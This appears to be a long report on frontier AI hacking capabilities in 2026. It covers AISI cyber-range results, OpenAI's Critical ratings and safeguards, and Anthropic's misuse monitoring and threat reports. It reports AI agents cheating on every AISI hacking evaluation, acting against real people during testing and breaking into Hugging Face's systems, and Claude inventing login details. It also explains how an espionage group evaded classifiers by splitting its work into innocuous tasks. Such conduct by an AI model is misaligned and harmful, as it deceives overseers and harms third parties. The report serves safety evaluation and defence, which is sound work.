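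Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, compared the model's skills to those of an advanced security researcher. Anthropic said its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction. The decision shows that a company can act on a danger outside its formal thresholds, but outsiders then have no rule for predicting when it will do so again.

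The main safeguard was the choice of customers. Classifiers watched for three kinds of use:

- Prohibited uses that are almost never legitimate, such as writing a computer worm.
- High-risk uses with some legitimate purposes, such as writing exploits.
- Mostly harmless uses, such as looking for vulnerabilities.

The classifiers did not block any of these, because defenders need to do some of the same work as attackers. Anyone who stole a partner's login would therefore have faced monitoring but no automatic block. For general releases of models with strong hacking skills, Anthropic planned to block the first kind and most of the second.

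Anthropic then widened access in stages. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that the company invited about 150 more organisations. In June, Anthropic released Mythos 5 to approved users and Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards, to the public. It said its tests suggested that breaking the cyber safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

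In August, Anthropic added Mythos 5 to its Claude Security product and announced a $35 million fund for open-source security, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Since 6 October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access, all of which include Anthropic's most capable models. The original Glasswing members moved to the Specialized Access level.

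The head start for defenders may be short. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models of this ability to become widely available within 6 to 12 months. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the best open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind the frontier. Anyone can download these models and run them without the developer's safeguards. If the same gap applied to Mythos Preview, an open model would match it between August and November 2026. AISI warns that its measurement does not predict whether open models will repeat such a large jump.

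### A simulated attack in 32 steps

AISI also tested whether models could carry out an entire attack. It built a cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) called "The Last Ones", with about 20 computers in four sections. The attacker starts with access to the network and has to reach sensitive data in a protected database. This takes 32 steps, including exploring the network, stealing login details and moving from one computer to the next. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

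Each model could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. An attempt with Opus 4.6 cost about $85. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the 32 steps form nine milestones, so researchers can also measure progress in failed attempts.

| Model | Average steps completed | Full completions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
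| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Not given | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | Not given | 3 of 10 |

The first two rows come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* and the other two from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The newer version of Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete AISI's simulated industrial network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

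Ten attempts are too few for a precise comparison. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally capable, the newer one would still do at least this much better about 18% of the time by chance. The newer version's success on the industrial network makes a real improvement more likely. According to Epoch AI, the Glasswing partners received the stronger version, so AISI's first results understated what the partners could do with it.

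AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access. The test range had no defenders and did not penalize models for setting off alarms, so the result does not show whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended company.

Later models went further, and GPT-6.2 Astra completed AISI's hardest range every time. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real systems, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In July AISI reported finding cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability, so testers also need to check how a model reached its answer.

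### How fast hacking ability doubles

AISI tracks progress with a time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes at 80% reliability, meaning it would succeed four times in five on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. The table includes two other estimates, and the last column shows how much the horizon would grow in a year under each.

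| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus Research, hacking tasks since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| METR's software tasks, as calculated by AISI | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

The Lyptus figure comes from The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially outperformed both of AISI's trends. In May, AISI said it was unclear whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

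AISI's tasks were no longer enough to measure how far ahead the new models were. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. Without failures on these tasks, AISI could not measure the model's limit. Its true horizon could be slightly or far above 12 hours, the length of the longest task.

The estimates also depend on how much computing power a model may use. AISI limits each task to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. Older models gained little from more tokens because they often failed to recover from mistakes, but AISI found that recent ones can make good use of 10 to 50 times as many. AISI's *More compute, more capability* says that raising the limit changes how fast progress appears. The standard test probably understates what the newest models can do for a determined attacker, who would not stop at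 AISI's limit.

### Whether the jump is real

Researchers were arguing about sudden abilities before Mythos Preview. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On some arithmetic problems, for example, models did very badly until they reached a certain size and then improved quickly.

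Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the choice of metric often creates the jump. If an answer counts only when every digit is right, a model can steadily get more digits right while its score stays near zero for a long time and then rises fast. When the researchers gave partial credit, the improvement looked much smoother.

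Later work suggests that the metric is only part of the explanation. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) found tasks on which models did no better than chance until they became good enough at predicting text. This happened even with metrics that gave partial credit.

The results for Mythos Preview also support both sides. On AISI's range, full completions went from none to three in ten, which looks like a new ability. The average number of steps completed rose from 16 to 22, a large but less abrupt gain. ExploitBench gives partial credit for 16 stages of writing an exploit, and every model tested could trigger the flaws. But only Mythos Preview could reliably get past the browser component's main protective barrier, so part of the jump remains even with partial credit.

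Epoch AI combined about 15 sets of results, mostly on writing exploits, into one score to avoid relying on a single test. On that score, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. This is good evidence of unusually fast progress in writing exploits, though the size of the lead is uncertain.

It is less clear how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. Epoch AI found that 21 organisations recorded 142% more serious vulnerabilities in April than their 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. But Glasswing had also paid for a lot of searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a program that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found only one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

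### Small gains at each step

Even if a model improves smoothly, the danger can rise suddenly. Small gains multiply, as in the 20-step task in the previous section, and an attacker usually gets little from half an attack. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, every step must succeed, and each has the same chance of success, *p*, regardless of what happened before. The chance of completing the attack is then:

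P = *p*³²

| Success at each step | Average steps before the first failure | Whole attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.7 | 3.4% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19.4% |
| 97% | 20.1 | 37.7% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 72.5% |

Raising the success rate of each step from 90% to 99% makes the attack about 21 times as likely to succeed. If each attempt costs $85, the average cost of a successful attack falls from about $2,500 to about $120.

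The attacker also needs less skill. At 90%, the model usually fails after about nine steps, and an expert has to take over. At 99%, most attempts finish without help, so someone who could never have done the work alone can start several attempts and wait for one to finish.

The formula suggests that Opus 4.6, which averaged 16 steps in AISI's tests, succeeded at about 95.3% of steps, and that Mythos Preview, which averaged 22, succeeded at about 97.6%. That gain of just over two points per step would have raised the chance of completing the range from about 21% to 46%. In the tests, Opus 4.6 completed the range in none of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 3 of 10. Both results are lower than predicted, though with so few attempts this could be chance.

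The average number of steps completed is therefore a better early warning for a safeguards team than the number of full completions. Opus 4.6 never finished the range, but it got halfway on average, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

### Where the calculation goes wrong

Some steps in a real attack are harder than others. If a model succeeds 99.9% of the time on each of 31 steps but only 10% of the time on the last, it will complete about 10% of its attacks. If the next model raises that last step to 90%, it will complete about 87%, even though it is no better at the other 31. GLM-5.2, an open model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of AISI's range and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked a particular hacking skill or could not keep a long plan going.

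A model can also try again after a failure. If it succeeds at a step 70% of the time and each try is independent, the chances are:

| Tries allowed per step | Success at each step | Whole attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | About 1 in 90,000 |
| 2 | 91% | 5% |
| 3 | 97.3% | 42% |

Noticing a mistake and retrying can therefore matter as much as being right the first time. This may be one reason newer models benefit more from large token budgets. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released before Mythos Preview and found no point at which extra computing stopped helping.

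Success at one step can also make success at the next more likely, for example because both need the same skill or because a good early plan helps throughout. Suppose a model has a 99% chance of success at each step in half of its attacks and a 95% chance in the other half. The average is 97%, but the model completes about 46% of its attacks instead of the 38% the simple formula gives.

Active defenders lower a model's success rate. If each step carries a 5% chance that someone notices and stops the attack, even a model that never makes a mistake will complete only about 19% of its attempts. Retries also become risky, since each one gives defenders another chance to notice. AISI plans to add active monitoring and responses to its ranges. More realistic tests also need secure containment, because when AISI compared an old range with a new one, it found agents acting against real people and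 organisations.

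## OpenAI's cybersecurity ratings from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-6.2

OpenAI has formal thresholds for hacking, which Anthropic did not have when it restricted Mythos Preview. In February 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, High in cybersecurity as a precaution. It was the first OpenAI model to receive that rating. About seven months later, on 1 September, OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as Critical.

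| Model | Date (2026) | Rating | Main evidence | Safeguards added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February | High, as a precaution | OpenAI could not show that it was below High | The first set for a High-rated model |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | By April | Below Critical | GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on AISI's hardest tasks | Stronger versions at each launch |
| GPT-5.6 | July | High | Found flaws and parts of exploits, but could not complete attacks on hardened targets | Classifiers that read the model's internal activity, and about ten times as much blocking |
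| GPT-6 Astra | September | Critical | Working attacks on a hardened browser and operating system | Stricter refusals for risky accounts, monitoring of the model's own actions, controls on internal use |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | November | Critical | Higher scores on a test of recent flaws | Stricter refusals for everyone, with exceptions for fewer customers |

### How GPT-5.6 stayed below Critical

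OpenAI uses three layers of safeguards against hacking: it trains its models to refuse harmful requests, runs classifiers, and later searches for misuse and acts against the people responsible. It says it has strengthened these safeguards with every launch since February.

By the end of April, GPT-5.5 had caught up with Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic was withholding. Digital Today reports that GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of AISI's hardest hacking tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview. It finished one task in just over 10 minutes that AISI thought would take an expert about 12 hours. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI saw GPT-5.5's performance as a sign that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models.

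OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains why the July models were rated only High. GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship, could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits, but it could not carry out a complete attack on a well-protected target by itself. OpenAI also judged the model better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. It argued that this gave defenders an opportunity, but warned that it might narrow as models improved. Less than two months later, OpenAI announced that Astra could build working attacks on well-protected software.

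### Two ways to reach Critical

OpenAI's framework has two conditions for Critical in cybersecurity, and a model needs to meet only one:

1. The model can find previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems and develop working exploits for them, at all levels of severity and without human intervention.
2. The model can devise and carry out new strategies for complete attacks on hardened targets when someone gives it only a high-level goal.

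The evidence OpenAI published on 1 September mostly concerns the first condition. In expert-led tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a web file. In a hardened operating system, it went from ordinary user permissions to full control.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better* wrongly describes the browser attack as running code without first testing it in a separate environment. OpenAI meant that the attack escaped the browser's sandbox, a barrier that keeps a malicious page away from the rest of the computer.

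These results are serious, but the condition requires "many" systems and they cover one browser and one operating system. The condition also allows no human intervention, and OpenAI did not explain in its announcement how much the experts guided the model. The designation therefore involved some judgement, though OpenAI had little to gain from exaggerating.

### From "cannot rule out" to a designation

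In August, OpenAI had said only that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. A similar doubt had been enough for OpenAI to rate GPT-5.3-Codex High in February, but with Astra it kept testing before it decided.

OpenAI tightened security without waiting for the decision. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, the company introduced isolated test environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and strengthened the encryption of its weights. It also paused any work with Astra that did not meet the new requirements. This was sensible because a Critical model needs safeguards during development, so waiting for certainty would have made them too late.

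Some of the delay came from a separate incident that did not involve Astra, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then stopped certain training for two weeks and held back some larger training runs for longer.

| | Development | Access |
|---|---|---|
| August: "cannot rule out" | OpenAI pauses work that does not meet the new security requirements | None for customers, with outside tests planned |
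| 1 September: Critical | OpenAI has restarted its large paused training run (28 August) but still holds back some experiments | A small group of testers is to get the advanced hacking abilities first |
| 3 September: release begins | Staff can use Astra widely only after alignment tests and a period of restricted use | Selected organisations first, then paying customers, with advanced hacking requests refused |

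OpenAI judged that its safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release. When it tested attempts to get around the models' refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful hacking requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The gap probably overstates the improvement. OpenAI says in Astra's system card that it expected the older models to do badly on its tests with fixed prompts, because the prompts were designed to break them. It took half of those prompts from an attacking model it had not used in training, to check that Astra had not just learned to resist familiar attacks.

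A refusal rate of 91.5% would also be too low without other safeguards. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰). OpenAI therefore needs classifiers and account-level monitoring, which can detect repeated attempts.

Customers began to get access two days after the designation, which left outsiders little time to question OpenAI's claim that the safeguards were sufficient.

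### Replacing a test that models have mastered

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the exploit-writing test that Anthropic had also used for Mythos Preview. The Indian Express reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%. Astra's perfect score means the test can no longer measure improvement.

Astra's training data might also have included some of the flaws, or other people's exploits for them. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Researchers had disclosed them all between June and August 2026. The training data ended on 30 April, according to The Indian Express, so Astra could not have memorised them.

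OpenAI also ran an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the new test. Without its result, a low score could have meant either a weak model or a hard test. Astra did much better than Sol and used far less text. While solving the tasks, Astra also found and used two unreported flaws, which it could not have copied from published work.

Infobae reports how often the newer models took control of the target program on this test:

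| Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 31.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 50.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 53.5% |

The new test gives OpenAI room to measure improvement again. GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 100% to 31.5%, but memory may not explain the whole drop. ExploitBench gives partial credit, whereas these figures count only full success, and the newer flaws may be harder to exploit.

Refusals might also have lowered Astra's score. The Indian Express says the tests ran without the usual safeguards, but OpenAI says its published results reflect the access it gives to approved defenders. With that access, the model may still refuse some requests.

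It is also unclear how precise the figures are. All three are consistent with ten attempts at each of the 20 flaws, or 200 per model. In that case, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol differ by only six successful attempts, which could easily be chance. The 22-point gain over GPT-6 Astra would be convincing if the attempts were independent. But if a model usually either succeeds every time or fails every time on a given flaw, the test provides closer to 20 independent results than 200, and the gain is much less certain.

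The test will also become less useful over time. Training data from the autumn of 2026 could include descriptions of all 20 flaws, so if the GPT-6.2 models' training data run past June, some of their gain may come from memorization. OpenAI could keep the test useful by collecting new flaws every few months and running both the old and new models on each set.

Testers can also measure how quickly and cheaply a model succeeds once it succeeds every time. AISI did this with its newest simulated network.

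### What outside testers found

Irregular's FrontierCyber test avoids the problem of memorised answers differently. It gives the model a goal, such as reading protected data, to achieve on current software and devices with no planted flaws. Irregular compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on the same snapshot of the test, so companies' fixes to their products did not affect the comparison.

| Irregular's tests | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
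|---|---|---|
| Real systems, easy | 14% | 63% |
| Real systems, medium | 15% | 30% |
| Real systems, hard | 17% | 39% |
| Real systems, elite | 0% | 0% |
| Attacks with many stages | 27% | 59% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database, a browser component and a mobile device. Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, so the browser attack alone would not have worked against an ordinary user. Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but had not succeeded against fully hardened targets.

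Infobae reports that GPT-6.2 Astra also solved none of Irregular's 15 elite challenges, the hardest level. That is reassuring, but 15 challenges are too few to show that the model can't carry out such attacks. If it had an 18% chance of solving each one, it would still fail all 15 about 5% of the time. Irregular's difficulty levels are predictions, and both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the next model might solve an elite challenge before it solves all the easier ones.

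AISI's results are closer to the second condition for Critical. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network that had stronger protections than the 32-step range Mythos Preview completed, and no planted attack route. AISI gave the models no login details and told them only to take administrative control of the network's research section, not how to do it.

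GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

Both Astra models scored 100%, but the newer one's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Lower pricing may account for some of the cost difference, since Infobae reports that OpenAI charges developers 20% less for the newer model.

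The network had automated protection on its computers but no security staff or AI system responding to the attack. AISI had turned off one Windows defence that did not work well in the simulation. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than intended. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI's plan to correct the error and to test starting points both outside and inside the network. It also calls the network "weakly defended", which fits AISI's earlier range but not this one.

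Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre as saying that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. Irregular's evasion scores, which barely changed from Sol to Astra, support his point about evasion.

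| Condition for Critical | Evidence that Astra meets it | Reasons for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown flaws in many hardened systems | Attacks on a browser and an operating system in OpenAI's tests, and several unknown flaws in Irregular's | Few published examples, and no success against Irregular's fully hardened targets |
| New strategies for complete attacks | AISI's network, with only a goal to work from, and 59% on Irregular's attacks with many stages | No human defenders, and a better starting position than AISI intended |

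AISI's results, published three months after OpenAI's designation, make the designation look more justified because there is now substantial evidence that Astra meets both conditions. AISI's and Irregular's findings on hardened targets do not necessarily conflict. A network can have strong security settings throughout and still contain software with an undiscovered flaw, whereas some of Irregular's challenges may require breaking a single product with very few flaws.

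### Further progress within the Critical level

Critical is OpenAI's highest rating, so the rating cannot show how much more dangerous GPT-6.2 Astra is than GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz suggests that OpenAI may need a higher level. He reads the results as a moderate gain in hacking ability. OpenAI's test of recent flaws and AISI's faster runs both suggest an improvement, although Irregular's tests showed none.

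A higher level would help only if it required OpenAI to do more. For example, it could limit a model to approved organisations until outside testers had tried to break the safeguards. Without such a rule, OpenAI has to decide on extra protections case by case.

OpenAI decided on stricter refusals for GPT-6.2 after jailbreak resistance fell. Infobae's account of this change matches the system card passages that Mowshowitz quotes.

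### What stricter refusals cost defenders

A security researcher may write an exploit to prove that a flaw is real, persuade a company to fix it, and check that the fix works. The public version of Astra helps review code for security problems but refuses to write even a demonstration exploit. OpenAI admits that the tighter limits on GPT-6.2 hinder legitimate research. It says the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for hacking tasks that its rules allow, so customers who upgrade to the more capable model may get less help with security.

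Even an accurate filter blocks many legitimate requests when attackers are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 security requests come from attackers. A filter that stops 95% of the attackers' requests and 5% of the others will block 95 harmful requests and 4,995 legitimate ones.

OpenAI's monitoring of the model's own actions can also interrupt work that has little to do with security, especially when an agent runs for a long time. In ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, users may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through the API stops. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the monitoring covers all outside use of Astra with tools and takes significant computing power.

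With GPT-5.6, OpenAI let users of ChatGPT and Codex send a blocked request to a less capable model. This lets people continue with simple tasks, but it doesn't help a defender who needs the stronger model's capabilities.

### Daybreak and the objections to it

OpenAI's main answer is Daybreak, a programme that gives vetted defenders a version with fewer refusals. OpenAI planned to use Daybreak Blue to extend defensive use of GPT-6 Astra beyond the first group of testers. Daybreak Red requires separate approval and has fewer members. When GPT-6.2 came out, only Red members could get Astra with reduced refusals. They may use it for an approved purpose, but OpenAI still monitors them and restricts the most dangerous help.

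On 5 November, OpenAI also introduced GPT‑6 Cyber, a specialised model for selected Red members. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws while staying within limits set by researchers. It is also rated Critical. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that it scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, up from 32.1% for its predecessor.

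The 81 Firefox flaws in that title are the best argument for the programme. Mozilla rated them all as high severity and has fixed many, some with the model's help. Earlier AI models had already searched the browser, so a defender limited to those models would probably have missed some of these flaws.

However, access goes first to organisations with resources. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* lists selected security partners, corporate security teams and trusted defenders as the first users. A volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program may find it harder to qualify, even though an attack on that program could affect thousands of companies. OpenAI can search such programs itself and report what it finds, but the volunteer then depends on OpenAI choosing their program.

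Finding many more flaws also creates more work for the maintainers who write the fixes. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to write working exploits for 948 flaws in Linux, an operating system that runs many of the world's servers. Business Today reports that 588 of those flaws were previously unknown. If maintainers cannot fix flaws as fast as models find them, giving defenders access will produce a long list of dangerous flaws that somebody has to keep secret.

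As with Project Glasswing, a stolen login would give an attacker much of the access meant for defenders. OpenAI has added protections against stolen credentials and limits some high-risk tools to approved internet addresses. These measures make theft harder, but they would do little to stop an employee of an approved company from misusing the access, so OpenAI still relies on monitoring.

The refusals may also stop being useful while they still harm defenders. If open-weight models stay 4 to 7 months behind, as AISI estimated in July, attackers could have a model like GPT-6 Astra without OpenAI's refusals between January and April 2027. This is a good reason to widen Daybreak quickly, but not a reason to drop the refusals now, since defenders can fix many flaws in a few months.

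Most organisations can improve their defences without access to Daybreak. After the AISI test, Haigh advised disconnecting services that don't need the internet, protecting administrators' accounts, keeping tested backups and fixing vulnerabilities within hours. He acknowledged that none of this is new. But organisations can only install a fix once someone has found the flaw and written the fix, and OpenAI's refusals most affect the people who do that work.

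## Misuse found after release: Anthropic's threat reports

Developers test a model before release, but customers then use it in ways the tests didn't cover, so safeguards teams also study real use. Anthropic has described how it does this and has published several reports on the misuse it found.

### How Anthropic studies live use

Classifiers check conversations as they happen. Anthropic runs several at once, each for one kind of harm, and they have to process trillions of tokens. They work quickly, but they usually assess one exchange at a time and cover only the harms they were built to detect. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, gives the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. That single request looks the same whether the user is testing the site or running a click farm, which produces fake clicks to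 cheat advertisers.

To find harms that nobody has listed, Anthropic groups conversations by topic with a system called Clio. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A language model summarises what the user asked for in each conversation and leaves out private details.
2. Clio turns each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups conversations whose numbers are close together.
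3. It discards groups with too few accounts or conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from Clio, gives fewer than 50 conversations as an example.
4. A model writes a title and description for each remaining group, again without private details.
5. A model checks the descriptions and removes any group that still reveals something private.

Staff can then browse the groups without reading anyone's conversation. In a test on 19,476 invented conversations with known topics, Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

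Anthropic relaxes these protections when it uses Clio to look for misuse. It keeps the small groups, leaves out the final privacy check, and lets a few authorised staff trace the results to individual accounts. Anthropic could not act against anyone without these changes, but they also mean that the published privacy results do not apply to these searches.

One search found many accounts being used to request search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were coordinated and removed them. Anthropic does not ban accounts automatically based on Clio's groups, so a person makes these decisions.

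Clio can also reveal mistakes in the classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues had a Claude model rate how concerning each conversation was, then looked for topics where its ratings differed from the classifiers' results. The classifiers had wrongly flagged job applications, programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. They had often missed translations of sexually explicit text. But the researchers treated the model's ratings as correct, so this method would not reveal a harm that both the model and the classifiers missed.

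Clio looks for patterns across many conversations, so it can miss a single dangerous user. To find such users, Anthropic uses hierarchical summarisation. A language model first summarises each exchange, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, in a few hundred. It then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually from one user, and reports on the overall pattern. For example, a thousand clicks that look innocent individually could become one report about a user who only clicks on advertisements. A reviewer who finds a report worrying reads the exchanges it cites and a random sample of others.

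Anthropic used this method when it launched computer use in October 2024. Staff compared summaries with the original exchanges and judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether the activity was harmful. The system also flagged attempts to buy ingredients and parts for explosives, which its instructions had not specifically covered. Apart from the work of known testers, the most harmful behaviour it found was some advertising spam on online marketplaces.

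The Threat Intelligence team investigates the most serious cases. It looks for unusual spikes in an account's activity, compares accounts with outside reports of attacks, and follows forums where criminals meet. Anthropic says investigators also try to identify who is responsible when there is enough evidence.

### The espionage campaign disclosed in November 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its coding tool. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases.

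People chose the targets and approved the main steps, but Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work. It bases this estimate partly on the pace and number of requests. Anthropic's announcement first said the attackers made thousands of requests per second. The next day, Anthropic corrected this to thousands in total, often several per second, which is still too fast for a person.

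The attackers claimed to be doing defensive testing for a cybersecurity firm and divided the work into tasks that each looked legitimate. A classifier that checked only one task was unlikely to flag it, but Anthropic eventually detected the attackers through their sustained activity. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

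Anthropic's tests had already shown its models' hacking skills doubling in six months, but the company was struck by how quickly attackers had used those skills on a large scale. A test of whether Claude refuses to attack a company would not have revealed this risk if Claude had no indication that it was taking part in an attack.

The case is good evidence that a model can do most of the work in a real intrusion, but the 80–90% figure does not measure uplift, and the case does not show how many more intrusions the group achieved by using Claude. A state-sponsored group can employ skilled hackers, and this one relied mostly on freely available security tools, so it might have carried out some of the same intrusions without Claude. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented login details, so the attackers had to check its work.

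Anthropic later studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. TechRadar's *The most dangerous attacker of the past year looked completely ordinary*, by a director at the software company Cribl, reports that the least capable attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most capable about 20. The espionage group used 30, similar to many medium-risk attackers, but received the maximum score on Anthropic's risk scale. The number of suspicious techniques is therefore a poor guide to which account is most dangerous. The order and speed of the steps, and how many run without a person, are more informative.

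### The September 2026 report

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas of harm.

| Area | Example |
|---|---|
| Cyber operations | A Russian espionage group that targeted more than 20 organisations |
| Influence operations | Work by state propaganda institutions |
| Surveillance | Systems for identifying and monitoring dissidents |
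| Scams and fraud | More than 20 dating apps on which AI personas posed as people |
| Biological misuse | Five cases of research that could also support weapons work |
| Conventional weapons | An engineering group in Yemen that worked on guided rockets and missiles |
| Distillation | Chinese AI companies that trained their own models on Claude's answers without permission |

The dating apps show why Anthropic needs to look beyond single conversations. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 personas talked to at least 25,000 people. The instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-play product, and no single exchange revealed that the company advertised its service as fully human.

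The people behind these operations used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no misuse of its stronger Fable and Mythos models except in one distillation case. Attackers had less opportunity to misuse these stronger models, because Fable 5 had been public only since June and Anthropic gives Mythos only to approved users.

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable or new, and says they are not typical, so readers cannot use them to calculate how common misuse is or whether it is increasing.

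### Five biology cases

| Research | Who used Claude | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the chikungunya virus, planned at a military institute | Virologists on a platform that hid where its users were | Blocked help with a grant application in May 2026, but Claude later helped edit research documents |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | One researcher, over several weeks | Kept the work on weaker models, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 |
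| How relatives of the smallpox virus evade the immune system | A customer of a reseller | Did not block it, and Opus 5 drafted a whole grant application in about an hour |
| Animal venoms, for painkillers and other medicines | A researcher in a state-supported programme | Mostly did not block it |
| Redesigned toxins, described largely as medical work | A researcher in a national programme | Mostly did not block it |

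In the bird flu case, Anthropic estimates that Claude gave limited uplift, mainly by helping with data analysis and study design. Anthropic had released Sonnet 4 in May 2025 with its ordinary ASL-2 protections. Strict filters on newer models left the researcher with this weaker model, as intended. This is safe only if Anthropic was right about how little Sonnet 4 can do.

Anthropic's main biology classifier did not block the last two cases because Anthropic designed it to stop novices from making known weapons, which is the danger behind CB-1. The users in these cases were experts working on new molecules, which is closer to the threat behind CB-2. Through monitoring, Anthropic found that experts were already using Claude for work the classifier did not cover.

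Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of states it considers adversaries. It found roughly 35 research efforts and called "most of them ordinary civilian science", though some could also have had harmful uses. Scripps News carried a CNN report that described all 35 as potentially concerning and didn't mention that most were ordinary civilian science. Its readers could easily conclude that Anthropic had found 35 suspected weapons projects in a month.

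### What the biology cases prove

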